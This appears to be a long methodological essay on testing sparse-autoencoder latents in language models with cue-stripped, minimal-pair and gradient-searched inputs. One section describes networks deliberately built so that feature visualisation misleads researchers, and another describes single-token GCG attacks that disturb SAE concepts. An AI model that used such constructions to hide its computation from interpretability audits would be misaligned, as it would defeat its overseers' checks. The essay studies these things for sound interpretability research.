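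In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two text classification tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They took the remaining accuracy as a sign of how familiar the damaged text was to the model. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens kept accuracy highest. Accuracy was up to 4.72 points lower when tokens were deleted than when attention to them was blocked, and up to 10.45 points lower when their embeddings were replaced with zeros than when they were masked. Averaging the model's predictions over plausible substitute words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method.

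Filling the gaps with plausible words should produce the most natural-looking sentences, so the poor result is odd if accuracy measures only familiarity. The substitutes probably changed the sentences' meaning, so the original label no longer applied. Accuracy is therefore a doubtful guide to which replacement leaves the most natural text.

Hase and colleagues also disagree with the argument for retraining. They say the cause of a drop is clear for a single trained model, because only the input changed. Their own objection is that the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends on things nobody meant to study. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. The mask token never appeared in that training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and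 the training settings. The importance score therefore partly reflects how the model was initialised, not only what it learned from data.

Their solution was to add a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged text and nearly erased the differences between removal methods, while lowering accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points. Like ROAR, though, this method changes the model, so it can't be used to study a model that already exists.

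Replacing the cues with ordinary words avoids most of these problems, so it is the edit to try first for most questions about cues. "After waiting in my office for an hour, my cat fell asleep" is grammatical, has the same length and keeps "cat" as the tenth word. But it also adds an office, and if offices lower a latent's activation for some unrelated reason, the latent will appear to depend on laps. Using several replacements (a shed, a corridor, a van) makes this mistake less likely.

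The replacement has to preserve the rest of the meaning, and a fluent one may not. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) notes that erasing and replacing words often produces ungrammatical text, and uses a sentence generator to keep the altered sentences natural. The generator turned "The man is walking his dog" into "A man is winning a race". That suited the paper's purpose of finding natural sentences that change a classifier's answer, but it would be useless for testing a latent for dogs, because the rest of the meaning changed too.

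### Invented words

Invented words can remove meaning while leaving the grammar intact. "After daxing in my fep for an hour, my cat fell asleep" replaces the cues "purring" and "lap" but keeps the original word endings and word order. The opposite edit keeps the cues and replaces the animal's name, as in "After purring in my lap for an hour, my wug fell asleep". A response at "wug" would show that the latent doesn't need the word "cat". It wouldn't show that the latent responds only to cues, because the model may have inferred from them that the wug is a cat.

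Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) ran the fullest test of this design in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, which examined probes, small models trained to read a property off another model's activations. Earlier work had trained probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, the diagram of which words depend on which, and many people took their success as evidence that models such as BERT encode syntax. But meaning also gives clues to structure. Someone who knows that dogs chase cats can guess how the three words connect without much grammar.

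To remove that clue, they took the test sentences from a standard collection of parsed English and replaced words with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing, wherever they had one with the right part of speech and inflection. They had 1,361 pseudowords, including inflected forms, or 2,377 if a form that can fill several grammatical roles is counted once for each role. The parse trees stayed the same, so probes trained on normal sentences should have done equally well on the new ones if they relied on syntax alone.

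All of them did worse. For one type of probe, the share of correctly identified connections fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline whose word representations ignore context. The other type predicts how far apart two words are in the tree, and its baseline ignores the words and guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead in correlation over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from connecting each word to its neighbour.

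The fall shows that good scores on normal sentences overstate how much syntactic information the probes were extracting. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell rightly do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because a probe that learned to use meaning on normal sentences may miss syntactic information that is there. Testing this would require training probes on pseudoword sentences too, and they had too few pseudowords to do so. They add that even a near-perfect score would not prove a deep grasp of syntax, because the task is simplified. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of the kind the probes predict, compared with more than a billion when the connections have directions and labels.

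Some of the fall in activation may also have nothing to do with meaning. Models usually split an unfamiliar word, such as "daxing" or "fep", into several tokens, so a sentence of pseudowords is longer and full of rare token combinations. Invented words suit questions about grammar and cases where any real replacement would bring in its own meaning. They are a poor choice for testing whether a latent needs a particular cue, because the odd spelling could lower the activation.

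### What "feline entity" changes

A researcher could reword the whole sentence in a dry register, for example as "Following sixty minutes of observation, the feline subject fell asleep". This removes the letters c-a-t, the lap, the purring and the affection while keeping the sentence grammatical, but it also adds a laboratory setting and several less common words. If latent 4414 still activates strongly, the researcher has shown in one step that none of the removed cues is necessary. If it doesn't, the researcher can't tell which change was responsible, so rewording is better for confirming a hypothesis than for forming one.

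"Feline entity" is an extreme case. Compared with the sentence about the purring pet, it changes at least four things:

- the word, from "cat" to "feline"
- the tone, from affectionate to clinical
- the frame, from a full sentence to a two-word fragment
- the frequency of the phrase, from something people often write ("my cat") to something they almost never do

The missing pet vocabulary is a fifth. Word order also matters, because the model processes "feline" before "entity". The activation at "feline" is therefore a response to one uncommon word with nothing before it, and the odd combination can affect only the activation at "entity".

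A better set of texts changes one of these at a time. Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single respect a minimal pair. The invented set below pairs a plain sentence without pet vocabulary with each of the other texts.

| Text | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|
| After waiting in my office for an hour, my cat fell asleep. | none |
| After purring in my lap for an hour, my cat fell asleep. | pet vocabulary |
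| Having remained in my office for one hour, my cat fell asleep. | tone |
| After waiting in my office for an hour, my feline fell asleep. | word |
| My cat | sentence frame |
| After waiting in my office for an hour, my auxiliary cat fell asleep. | frequency of the phrase |
| After waiting in my office for an hour, my dog fell asleep. | animal |

Suppose the activations at the animal word, again invented, are 38 in the first row, 40 with pet vocabulary, 37 with the formal tone, 33 for "feline", 36 for the bare "My cat", 14 for "auxiliary cat" and 0 for the dog. Removing laps and affection then hardly changes the activation, and replacing "cat" with "feline" lowers it only slightly, but unusual phrasing lowers it a lot. A weak response to "feline entity" would therefore be poor evidence that the latent depends on pet cues, since the unusual phrasing could explain it. If the activations were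 11 for "feline" and 36 for "auxiliary cat", the word "feline" would be the more likely explanation.

The separation is never perfect. "My feline" is rarer than "my cat", so changing the word also changes the frequency somewhat, and "auxiliary" adds a meaning of its own. Using several sentences per row, with different rare adjectives and settings, averages out some of these effects. A researcher can also vary both the animal and the cues in a two-by-two design to test whether they reinforce each other.

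A minimal pair can differ by more than the fewest possible words. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) makes this point about removing references to a sensitive attribute, such as sexual orientation, from online comments. A longer text often refers to the attribute in several places, sometimes implicitly, so removing it takes several edits. Changing only "cat" to "dog" in a story that also mentions whiskers and a litter tray makes a bad test, because those details still suggest a cat.

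### Language models as editors

Writing hundreds of such pairs by hand is slow, so researchers now often use a language model. The simplest method generates new examples rather than pairs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has a model write texts similar to those that activate a latent, and scores the latent by the share of new texts that also activate it. The prompt omits a description of the latent because, in early trials, including one made the texts less likely to activate it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) starts from a description and asks for natural, varied sentences of 15 to 30 words. Both methods can help check whether a latent responds reliably, but neither removes cues, and both may add them, as fluent rewriting can in a gradient search.

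In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to counter the cues. Other researchers had identified latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and had interpreted them as representing reasoning. But reasoning text also contains many words like "wait" and "therefore". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best distinguished the two kinds of text and inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each latent into text without reasoning. Across these combinations, between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active.

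That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations that used the three main models, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations). Even 23% is a serious problem for the original interpretation.

They then tested 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used each latent's top examples to guess what pattern the latent detected, then wrote two kinds of text. The first contained the pattern but no reasoning, and succeeded if it raised the latent's activation above half its maximum on the original examples. The second paraphrased real reasoning, and succeeded if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. For latent 4414, the equivalents would be "After purring in my lap for an hour, the massage cushion switched itself off" and the sentence about the feline subject. None of the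 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that any of these latents tracks reasoning regardless of wording, but the method is designed to find failures. The writer had up to ten rounds per latent and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Even a latent that detects cats well would probably fail on some clumsy paraphrase within ten rounds, and a paraphrase can also lose part of the reasoning it was supposed to keep. Knowing what share of all paraphrases fail to activate a latent would be more informative than knowing that three of them fail.

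Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how cleanly a language model can remove one feature from a text. They studied latents that help to distinguish human from machine-written text. They gave a smaller Gemini model the description of one latent at a time and asked it to paraphrase a document so as to remove only that feature. On a scale where 1 is complete removal, the target latent's activation shifted by between 0.25 and 0.74 on average, depending on the detector and dataset, and the other active latents shifted by between 0.07 and 0.27. In the best case the target shifted by 0.74 and the others by 0.14. In the worst case the target shifted by 0.25 and the others by 0.22, so the edit affected the other latents almost as much as the target. When Dugan and colleagues kept only latents whose descriptions predicted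 their activations well, the worst case improved to 0.63 for the target and 0.27 for the others.

A researcher who asks for "the same sentence without the pet vocabulary" should therefore check that the latents for pets are no longer active and that the activations of unrelated latents have changed little. Stricter instructions may help. For questions about people, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) instructs the model to edit only the clause that states the chosen attribute, leave every other clause unchanged, and add no new facts. This works best when each attribute has its own clause, which is true of most of those questions but seldom of sentences that express affection for a cat.

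*RATE* (2024) offers a way to detect unintended edits. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers, and uses another language model to change one attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment. The rewriter also tends to alter grammar and tone. If it changed only the sentiment, a second rewrite that restored the sentiment should return the scores to their original values, but it does not. For the cat sentence, one would have the model remove the pet vocabulary and then put it back. One would then compare the two rewritten sentences, rather than the stripped one and the human original, so that both contain the rewriter's unintended changes.

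## How an unnatural input can activate a feature for a different reason

A well-matched pair of sentences controls what changes in the text, but not how the model processes the changed sentence. "Feline entity" could activate latent 4414 without involving the components that respond to ordinary sentences about cats. Some causes of this mainly affect prompts from a gradient search, which selects for high activation over many rounds. Others affect any short or oddly worded phrase, including one written by a person.

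### Several triggers in one prompt

Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches on a "for example" neuron, neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. The neuron also responds to "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish word "ejemplo". Writers seldom put two of these side by side, but some of the searches produced prompts that do, ending in "ie example, if" or "example f.ie." Thompson and colleagues think that several phrases contribute to the activation, so a prompt can activate the neuron more strongly by including more than one.

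If they are right, a stacked prompt reveals something about the real circuit. Suppose one group of components detects "example", another detects "i.e.", and both feed into the neuron. Ordinary text rarely contains both phrases, so it would rarely show that the two contributions add up. But the total may be higher than anything the neuron reaches on ordinary text, and later layers may respond abnormally to a value that high. A stacked prompt is therefore better evidence about the neuron's inputs than about its normal role in the model.

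Stacking doesn't explain all of the high activations, though. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the searches reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The table shows how five of the prompts ended.

| End of the prompt | Mean cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
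| "(so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "example," after a garbled string | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The readable stacked prompt activates the neuron less than the readable prompt with a plain "so for example". Nonsense followed by a single "example" activates it most, so the text around the trigger must matter too.

To check for stacking, a researcher can run each part of the prompt alone in the same position. Suppose latent 4414 never exceeds 40 on natural text but reaches 52 on "kitty feline cat" (invented numbers). If each word alone reaches at least 30, the latent is probably responding to cats as usual and the excess comes from repetition. If no word exceeds 5, the individual words don't explain the activation on the full prompt.

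L10.N5 also shows why weak responses are hard to interpret. Nearly everything that activates it above 5 has to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts also activate it below 5, so a phrase that raises it to 4 is very little evidence of what it represents. Removing cues from an input tends to lower the activation, which can move a response from the range where a neuron has one clear meaning into the range where it has several.

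### Interference between features

A model can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving the features directions that partly overlap. This is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that one reads off along the direction $v_j$ of feature $j$ as

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

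where $h$ is the list of activations and $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with $v_j$. Few features are active on a natural input, so the sum normally stays small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that a model can learn negative biases that cancel a small amount of interference, but an unusual input can produce more than the bias cancels.

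Suppose, with invented numbers, that latent 4414 has a bias of −3 and overlaps by 0.1 with many unrelated features. A sentence about gardening activates 6 of them at a strength of 2. Together they add 6 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, so the bias keeps the latent at zero. A strange prompt that activates 60 of them at the same strength adds 12, so the latent reaches 9 even though no cat feature is active and the prompt may have nothing to do with cats.

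The best evidence that this happens comes from small networks in which researchers can control the overlap. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to identify one of several classes after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes, then used gradients to find adversarial examples. The changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random directions scored 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions that didn't overlap, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. When they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes didn't change that class's inputs.

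The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In image classifiers with 10 classes, predicted and actual attack patterns correlated at 0.89 when the layer before the output had 2 dimensions, but at only 0.16 when it had 10. Networks without such a bottleneck showed a strong effect only when heavy regularisation made them use few of their dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary. Gorton and Lewis found that image networks trained to resist attacks were easier for an SAE to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition. But they couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so their paper's title overstates their evidence.

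Language models have overlapping features too. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues identified pairs of SAE latents that have unrelated meanings but interfere strongly. In one illustration, they add the direction of a "Beethoven" latent to the model's activations while the model completes a sentence about a new recipe. They also found that patterns of interference carry over between models with different architectures and training.

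Repeating an experiment on a second model is therefore a weaker check than it seems. In the small networks, the share of attacks that also worked on a separately trained copy rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data led the copies to arrange their features more similarly. If a strange prompt activates a cat latent in two language models, the cause may be an accidental overlap between features that both models share.

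An unusually large number of active latents is one sign of interference. In the last stage of the image network ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis counted an average of 126 active latents on ordinary images and 351 on images altered by a strong attack that took many small steps. A weaker, one-step attack produced 128, so a normal count doesn't rule out interference. A high count doesn't prove it either, since an SAE may also activate too many latents when the activations are unlike those it was trained on.

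Interference is a bigger worry for gradient-built prompts than for "feline entity". A search that keeps the most activating candidates will keep words that overlap with the feature by accident as readily as words for cats. Nobody chose "feline entity" for its activation, so it would be a surprising coincidence if accidental overlaps added up to a large one. Even in gradient search, interference is unlikely to explain most results on SAE latents, because the strongest prompts in Cardoso and colleagues' study mostly had a recognisable theme, which a sum of unrelated overlaps would seldom produce.

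### The start of a text

The first token of a text is a special case in many language models. *House of Cards* (2024) describes massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed dimensions. Depending on the model, they occur at the first position whatever the input, or at delimiters such as punctuation. They appear after the first few layers and shrink again near the last one. Later tokens also direct a large share of their attention to these positions, which are called attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) note in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that sinks attract attention regardless of what the tokens there mean.

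Researchers disagree about how massive activations and attention sinks are related. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces attention sinks to one early layer, where the first token's activations suddenly grow. Sun and colleagues found that an architectural change could separate massive activations from sinks, and concluded that the two have distinct functions. But both papers report that massive activations make a token's internal state nearly constant. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, the first token's state after that layer points in almost the same direction for every input.

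Activations at the first token give a latent little information about which word is there. If "feline" is in that position, its activations may look much like those of "granite" would, so a latent that responds to "feline" everywhere else may stay at zero. A very large value in one dimension could also cause the opposite error by activating a latent that depends only slightly on that dimension.

Gemma's tokenizer normally puts a special marker at the start of every text, so the marker occupies the abnormal first position. If a researcher forgets to include the marker, "feline" takes that position instead. Even with the marker, the lack of context is unusual. Titles and list entries can begin this way, but most words in the training data have a good deal of text before them.

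Putting the phrase after several neutral openings, such as "The report mentioned a feline entity", tests whether position is responsible. If the activation rises from 0 to 30, the zero had more to do with position or missing context than with pet cues. It also helps to check which token the activation comes from. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) follows all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models with different kinds of attention. The massive activations were concentrated on "Summer" and the first full stop. Adding a full stop to "feline entity" and reading the latent there could therefore replace one abnormal position with another.

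This problem may affect latent 4414 less than a latent in the middle of the model, because latent 4414 is in layer 24 of 26 and massive activations shrink towards the last layers. But the earlier layers still process the phrase, and any distortion there can affect what reaches layer 24.

### Rare and oddly split tokens

Training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when the token occurs in the training text. If a token almost never occurs, its embedding may stay close to its random starting value, and its effect on a latent may be partly accidental. A gradient search can choose any token in the vocabulary, so it can find these accidental effects. A person who rewords a sentence will rarely use such a token, but may well use a word that the tokenizer splits into unfamiliar pieces.

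A neuron's response to a strange spelling may be genuine rather than an artefact. L10.N5 reacts strongly to "exmaple" and to "example" with a line break in the middle. A prompt that ends in "For exampl," raises its activation to 8.06, higher than the fluent prompt with "so for example" does. Misspellings are common on the web, so the model has probably learned to assemble the pieces into the intended word and then process it as usual. In that case, the misspelling is a real but rare trigger. Thompson and colleagues count finding such triggers as an advantage of gradient search, because the alternative is to scan a very large dataset.

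Changing the spelling again can help distinguish the two explanations. A neuron that responds to the intended word should also respond to other recognisable misspellings, and to the correct spelling in the same position. If it responds to only one exact string, and stops responding when the capitalisation or the typo changes slightly, it is more likely that the tokens in that string activate it by accident.

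Neuronpedia's list of promoted tokens includes " feline" with a leading space, the form the word takes in the middle of a sentence. At the start of a prompt there is no space, so the model receives a different token or several fragments. Placing "feline entity" after a neutral opening would restore the usual token, but it would also change the phrase's position, so either change could cause a higher activation. A prompt that starts with a space followed by "feline entity" helps to separate the two causes, because it restores the usual token while keeping the phrase at the start.

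### Errors in the dictionary

Unusual processing can occur in the SAE as well as in the language model. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from ordinary text and may represent unfamiliar ones badly. Many SAEs also have sharp thresholds. The SAEs for Gemma use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. If the threshold were 6, an input of 5.9 would give an activation of 0, while an input of 6.1 would give 6.1. A tiny change in the model's activations can therefore make a concept seem to disappear.

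In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tried to cause such changes by altering a single token. They used a version of GCG on short texts such as news titles and harmful instructions, with SAEs from two Gemma 2 models and a Llama model. They appended "The previous sentence is about" to each text and recorded which latents were active at the end.

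In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, one new token nearly doubled the overlap between a text's active latents and those of an unrelated text. When the aim was instead to reduce the overlap with the text's original latents, one token cut it to between 20% and 30%. The attacks could manipulate more than 60% of the individual latents selected for testing, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. Li and colleagues also turned off several latents with clear, consistent labels on Neuronpedia, in texts that normally activate them strongly.

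They attribute the changes to the SAE because the model's own activations seemed to keep the original meaning. For each dataset, they trained a probe to detect one broad property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in several cases did not raise it. The new token also rarely affected the model's summary of the text.

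That evidence is weaker than it seems, because a harmfulness probe can give the same answer while much else in the activations changes. The attacks also altered the text, so some latents should have changed. For instance, if the new token is a composer's name, a music latent should activate, and a harmfulness probe wouldn't detect this correct response. Li and colleagues didn't compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an attack, which would have measured more directly how much its behaviour changed. Their results show that SAE descriptions are easy to disturb, but not how much of the disturbance is error.

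One of their control experiments is closer to the case of "feline entity". They asked GPT-4.1-mini to replace one word of a text with a synonym, without trying to maximise the effect. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed the same, and none of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off. This is moderately reassuring for a change from "cat" to "feline", though the tracked latents were the text's most and least active ones, and the synonym didn't necessarily replace the word they depended on.

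A probe can also help locate the problem. It would be trained on varied natural sentences to detect cats from layer 24 activations, then applied to "feline entity". If the probe detects a cat while latent 4414 is at zero, the information has reached the layer but the latent does not respond to it. If neither responds, the model may not have connected the phrase with cats. The probe may also fail on strange inputs, so agreement between the two is more informative if the probe works on other unusual phrases.

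### Prompts that look like tests

People usually write to chat models for a reason, but the bare phrase "feline entity" has no request, context or obvious purpose. If a chat model has learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use, the phrase might activate features for quizzes or evaluations as well as features for its content, and the quiz or evaluation features could affect latent 4414. For example, they might make the model more likely to treat the phrase as a crossword clue.

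This is a conjecture about latents that the experiments above don't test. It is less of a concern for a model trained only to continue text, although its training data also includes many quizzes. A simple check is to put the same words in a plausible message, such as a request to translate a museum label that mentions a "feline entity". If the response disappears, the test-like form may have caused it, although the new context may have removed it for other reasons.

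A network can very easily tell artificial images from natural ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from images produced by gradient search, including unfinished images from intermediate steps. It correctly classified 99.49% of images it had not been trained on. They then used it to build a network deliberately designed so that gradient search gives the wrong answer.

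### A circuit that separates the two kinds of input

The construction starts with Inception-V1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In one example, unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. Geirhos and colleagues add the classifier as unit $E$, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a search image. Three more units combine the signals:

$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE)$$

$$C = \max(0,\ F + kE - k)$$

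$$A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is at least as large as the highest activation of $D$ or $F$. For example, suppose $k = 100$ and a photograph of a feather gives $F = 30$ and $D = 2$ (invented numbers). Since $E = 1$, $B$ is max(0, 2 − 100) = 0 and $C$ is max(0, 30 + 100 − 100) = 30, so $A$ is 30. On every photograph that the classifier gets right, $A$ equals the feather unit's activation.

Gradient search starts from random noise, so $E$ is 0. $C$ is then max(0, $F$ − 100), which is always 0, and $B$ equals $D$. The gradient can flow only through the donut unit, so each step makes the image look more like a donut. The classifier recognises the intermediate images too, so $E$ stays at 0 throughout. The search ends with a picture of a donut and a high activation, even though $A$ never responds to donuts in photographs.

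Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's search produced another unit's image. In another variant, the searches produced the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on its ordinary task hardly changed, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the manipulation. The network's top guess was correct for 68.744% of test photographs, compared with 69.146% before, and the small loss came from the classifier's occasional mistakes.

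Their proof that such a circuit always works assumes that natural images and search images never coincide. That is plausible for a search that begins with noise and never produces anything like a photograph. It is less plausible for language, because a search that strongly penalizes disfluent text can find a prompt that someone might write. No classifier could perfectly separate two sets of texts that overlap. Fluency therefore offers some protection against this failure, although a classifier that is usually right could still mislead most searches.

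Another method does without the classifier. Gradient search usually pushes a unit to a much higher activation than any photograph does, and Geirhos and colleagues made use of that gap. Next to a unit with output $y$ they placed a silent unit, one that never activates on the training images, and added its output $\Delta y$:

$$\bar{y} = y + \Delta y$$

The silent unit has a large negative bias, so $\Delta y$ is zero until $y$ exceeds its natural range. The silent unit then dominates the sum, and the search starts optimising whatever pattern the researchers gave that unit. They did this to all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier. The searches then produced nearly identical images for all of them, and accuracy on photographs didn't change.

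Silent units are another reason to be cautious about prompts that push a latent above its dataset maximum, as many of EPO's do in *ContextBench*. At those levels, a component that is inactive on ordinary text could become the main cause of the activation without anyone noticing. A researcher who wants to know how a latent behaves in normal use should also look at prompts that keep its activation within the natural range.

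Both networks were built to deceive, and there is no reason to think that Gemma contains a fooling circuit. They show that a network can process constructed inputs in a way unrelated to how it processes natural ones. How often ordinary training produces something similar is an empirical question, though Geirhos and colleagues found that in an unmodified Inception-V1, search images and photographs of the same class activated quite different units through most of the layers. Manipulation can also make the maximally activating natural examples misleading, if the silent unit's bias is weak enough for the unit to activate on the top few percent of photographs.

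### What a peak leaves unknown

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better search could guarantee a reliable answer. They imagined a perfect search that finds the input $x_{\max}$ with the highest possible activation and the input $x_{\min}$ with the lowest, and reports both activations. A researcher then uses the two inputs and their activations to predict the unit's activation $f(x)$ on some other input $x$.

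A researcher who knows nothing else can always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better. Let $g$ be the prediction that some method makes from the four facts. For every function $f$ in a broad class, there is another function $f'$ in the class with the same four facts and

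$$\max_x |f'(x) - g(x)| \ \ge\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof uses two functions of a single number $x$. Both have their lowest activation (0) at $x = 0$ and their highest (40) at $x = 1$. The first stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs in a straight line to 40. The second climbs to 40 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. A perfect search can return the same results for both, yet at $x = 0.5$ the first function is at 0 and the second is at 40. A prediction of 20 is off by 20 for both functions, and any other prediction is further off for one of them.

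The function that rises late is like a cat latent that activates only on text very close to the best prompt, and the one that rises early is like a cat latent that activates on anything to do with cats. We can't tell from the best prompt which kind of latent we have, so we can't tell whether it activates on "feline entity".

The result holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained in the standard way, and for functions that only rise or only fall. A related theorem shows that the researcher can't be sure whether a new activation is closer to the highest value or the lowest. For convex functions, whose graphs curve only upwards, researchers can put a somewhat tighter limit on the error, but they still can't predict the activation as accurately as they like. The four facts are guaranteed to be enough only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

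The theorem rules out only a guarantee that a method will predict well. For each function that a method predicts badly, there may be many that it predicts well, and the theorem doesn't show which kind training tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, so one can't dismiss them as too contrived for a network to learn. But they leave open how often trained networks resemble these functions. Answering that would require a much better theory of what training produces.

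The theorem also measures error at the worst input in the whole space, which for images includes every possible pattern of noise. A method could fail on some of these and still do well on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues discuss experiments by Borowski and colleagues in which people saw optimised images for a unit and had to say which of two photographs activated it strongly. People did better than chance, so the optimised images carried some useful information. The task was fairly easy, since one photograph had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one, and natural examples helped people more.

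The theorem also doesn't apply to cue-stripped inputs in quite the same way. A researcher who runs "feline entity" through the model measures the latent's value on that phrase and doesn't have to predict it from a peak. But predicting the latent's value on untested sentences still requires some assumption about how smoothly its activation varies between similar texts. Knowing a few more peaks doesn't remove the need for that assumption, because two functions can share several peaks and still differ greatly close to them.

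If simpler functions are easier to predict, people should find units that compute them easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 whose interpretability to people had been measured in earlier work. They measured how sharply the gradient turned as a search moved away from a strongly activating photograph, assuming that a straighter path indicates a simpler function. Units with straighter paths tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The correlation held only for the first few steps, and a different measure of straightness gave no significant result, so they describe the evidence as preliminary. They recommend using optimised images to come up with hypotheses and other methods, including natural examples, to confirm them.

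## Measuring how natural the input is

An artefact comes from the unusual form of an input, so the first and easiest check is to measure how unusual the input is. A researcher can score the text with one run of a language model. Scoring the activations takes more work because the researcher also needs activations from natural text for comparison.

### Cross-entropy needs a matching yardstick

EPO's fluency penalty, the mean cross-entropy per token, can also score a finished prompt. For comparison, Thompson and colleagues scored 12-token slices of the Pile, the same length as their prompts. Under Pythia-12B, the slices' scores had a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so the researchers count any prompt that scores below 6 as within the training distribution.

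Each extra standard deviation multiplies the perplexity by about 3. The table puts two of the "dog" prompts on this scale.

| Text | Mean cross-entropy | Perplexity | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 12-token slice of the Pile | 3.7 | 40 | 0 |
| One standard deviation above | 4.8 | 122 | 1.0 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 5.34 | 208 | 1.5 |
| Two standard deviations above | 5.9 | 365 | 2.0 |
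| "canine reading Bh triv" and fragments | 9.84 | 18,840 | 5.6 |

"Canine not running" passes, although it's hard to imagine anyone writing it, so the cutoff is generous. Reporting the share of natural slices that score worse than the prompt would be more informative, because cross-entropies needn't follow a bell curve.

A perplexity baseline is valid only for texts of one length. A model has little context at the start of a text, so perplexities that are normal for 12 tokens look high compared with those of long documents. Perplexity also varies more among short texts, because a few surprising tokens can dominate the average. A baseline from one model shouldn't be reused for another, which may predict text better or split it into different tokens. For latent 4414, the researcher should score both the prompt and the natural slices with Gemma 2 2B and ignore the threshold of 6.

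The kind of writing also matters. Some detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text, and *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) shows that this wrongly flags formal human prose. On a scale where 0.5 means that formal and informal human writing look equally machine-like, the raw score gave 0.78. Adjusting for the likelihood expected of human text lowered the result to 0.51. A dry phrase about a feline patient should therefore be compared with veterinary notes, not web pages in general.

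A very low score can be a warning too, because the model may have memorised the text. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) compares a text's surprise with the surprise expected from the model's own predictions. It suggests that if a long passage from a book is much less surprising than expected, the book was almost certainly in the training data. "Curiosity killed the cat" may score low for this reason, which would make it a doubtful example of how the model handles cats.

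### What an average hides

Suppose that "feline" and "entity" each have a cross-entropy of 10 (all numbers in this example are invented). Alone, the phrase has a mean of 10 and a perplexity of about 22,000. In a 12-token sentence whose other tokens average 3.5, the same two values give a mean of (20 + 35) / 12 = 4.6, well within the normal range for the Pile. The ordinary words lower the mean, so it helps to look at each token's score as well. One of the real prompts for the "for example" neuron ends in "(ie example, if" and has a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost exactly average, despite its peculiar ending.

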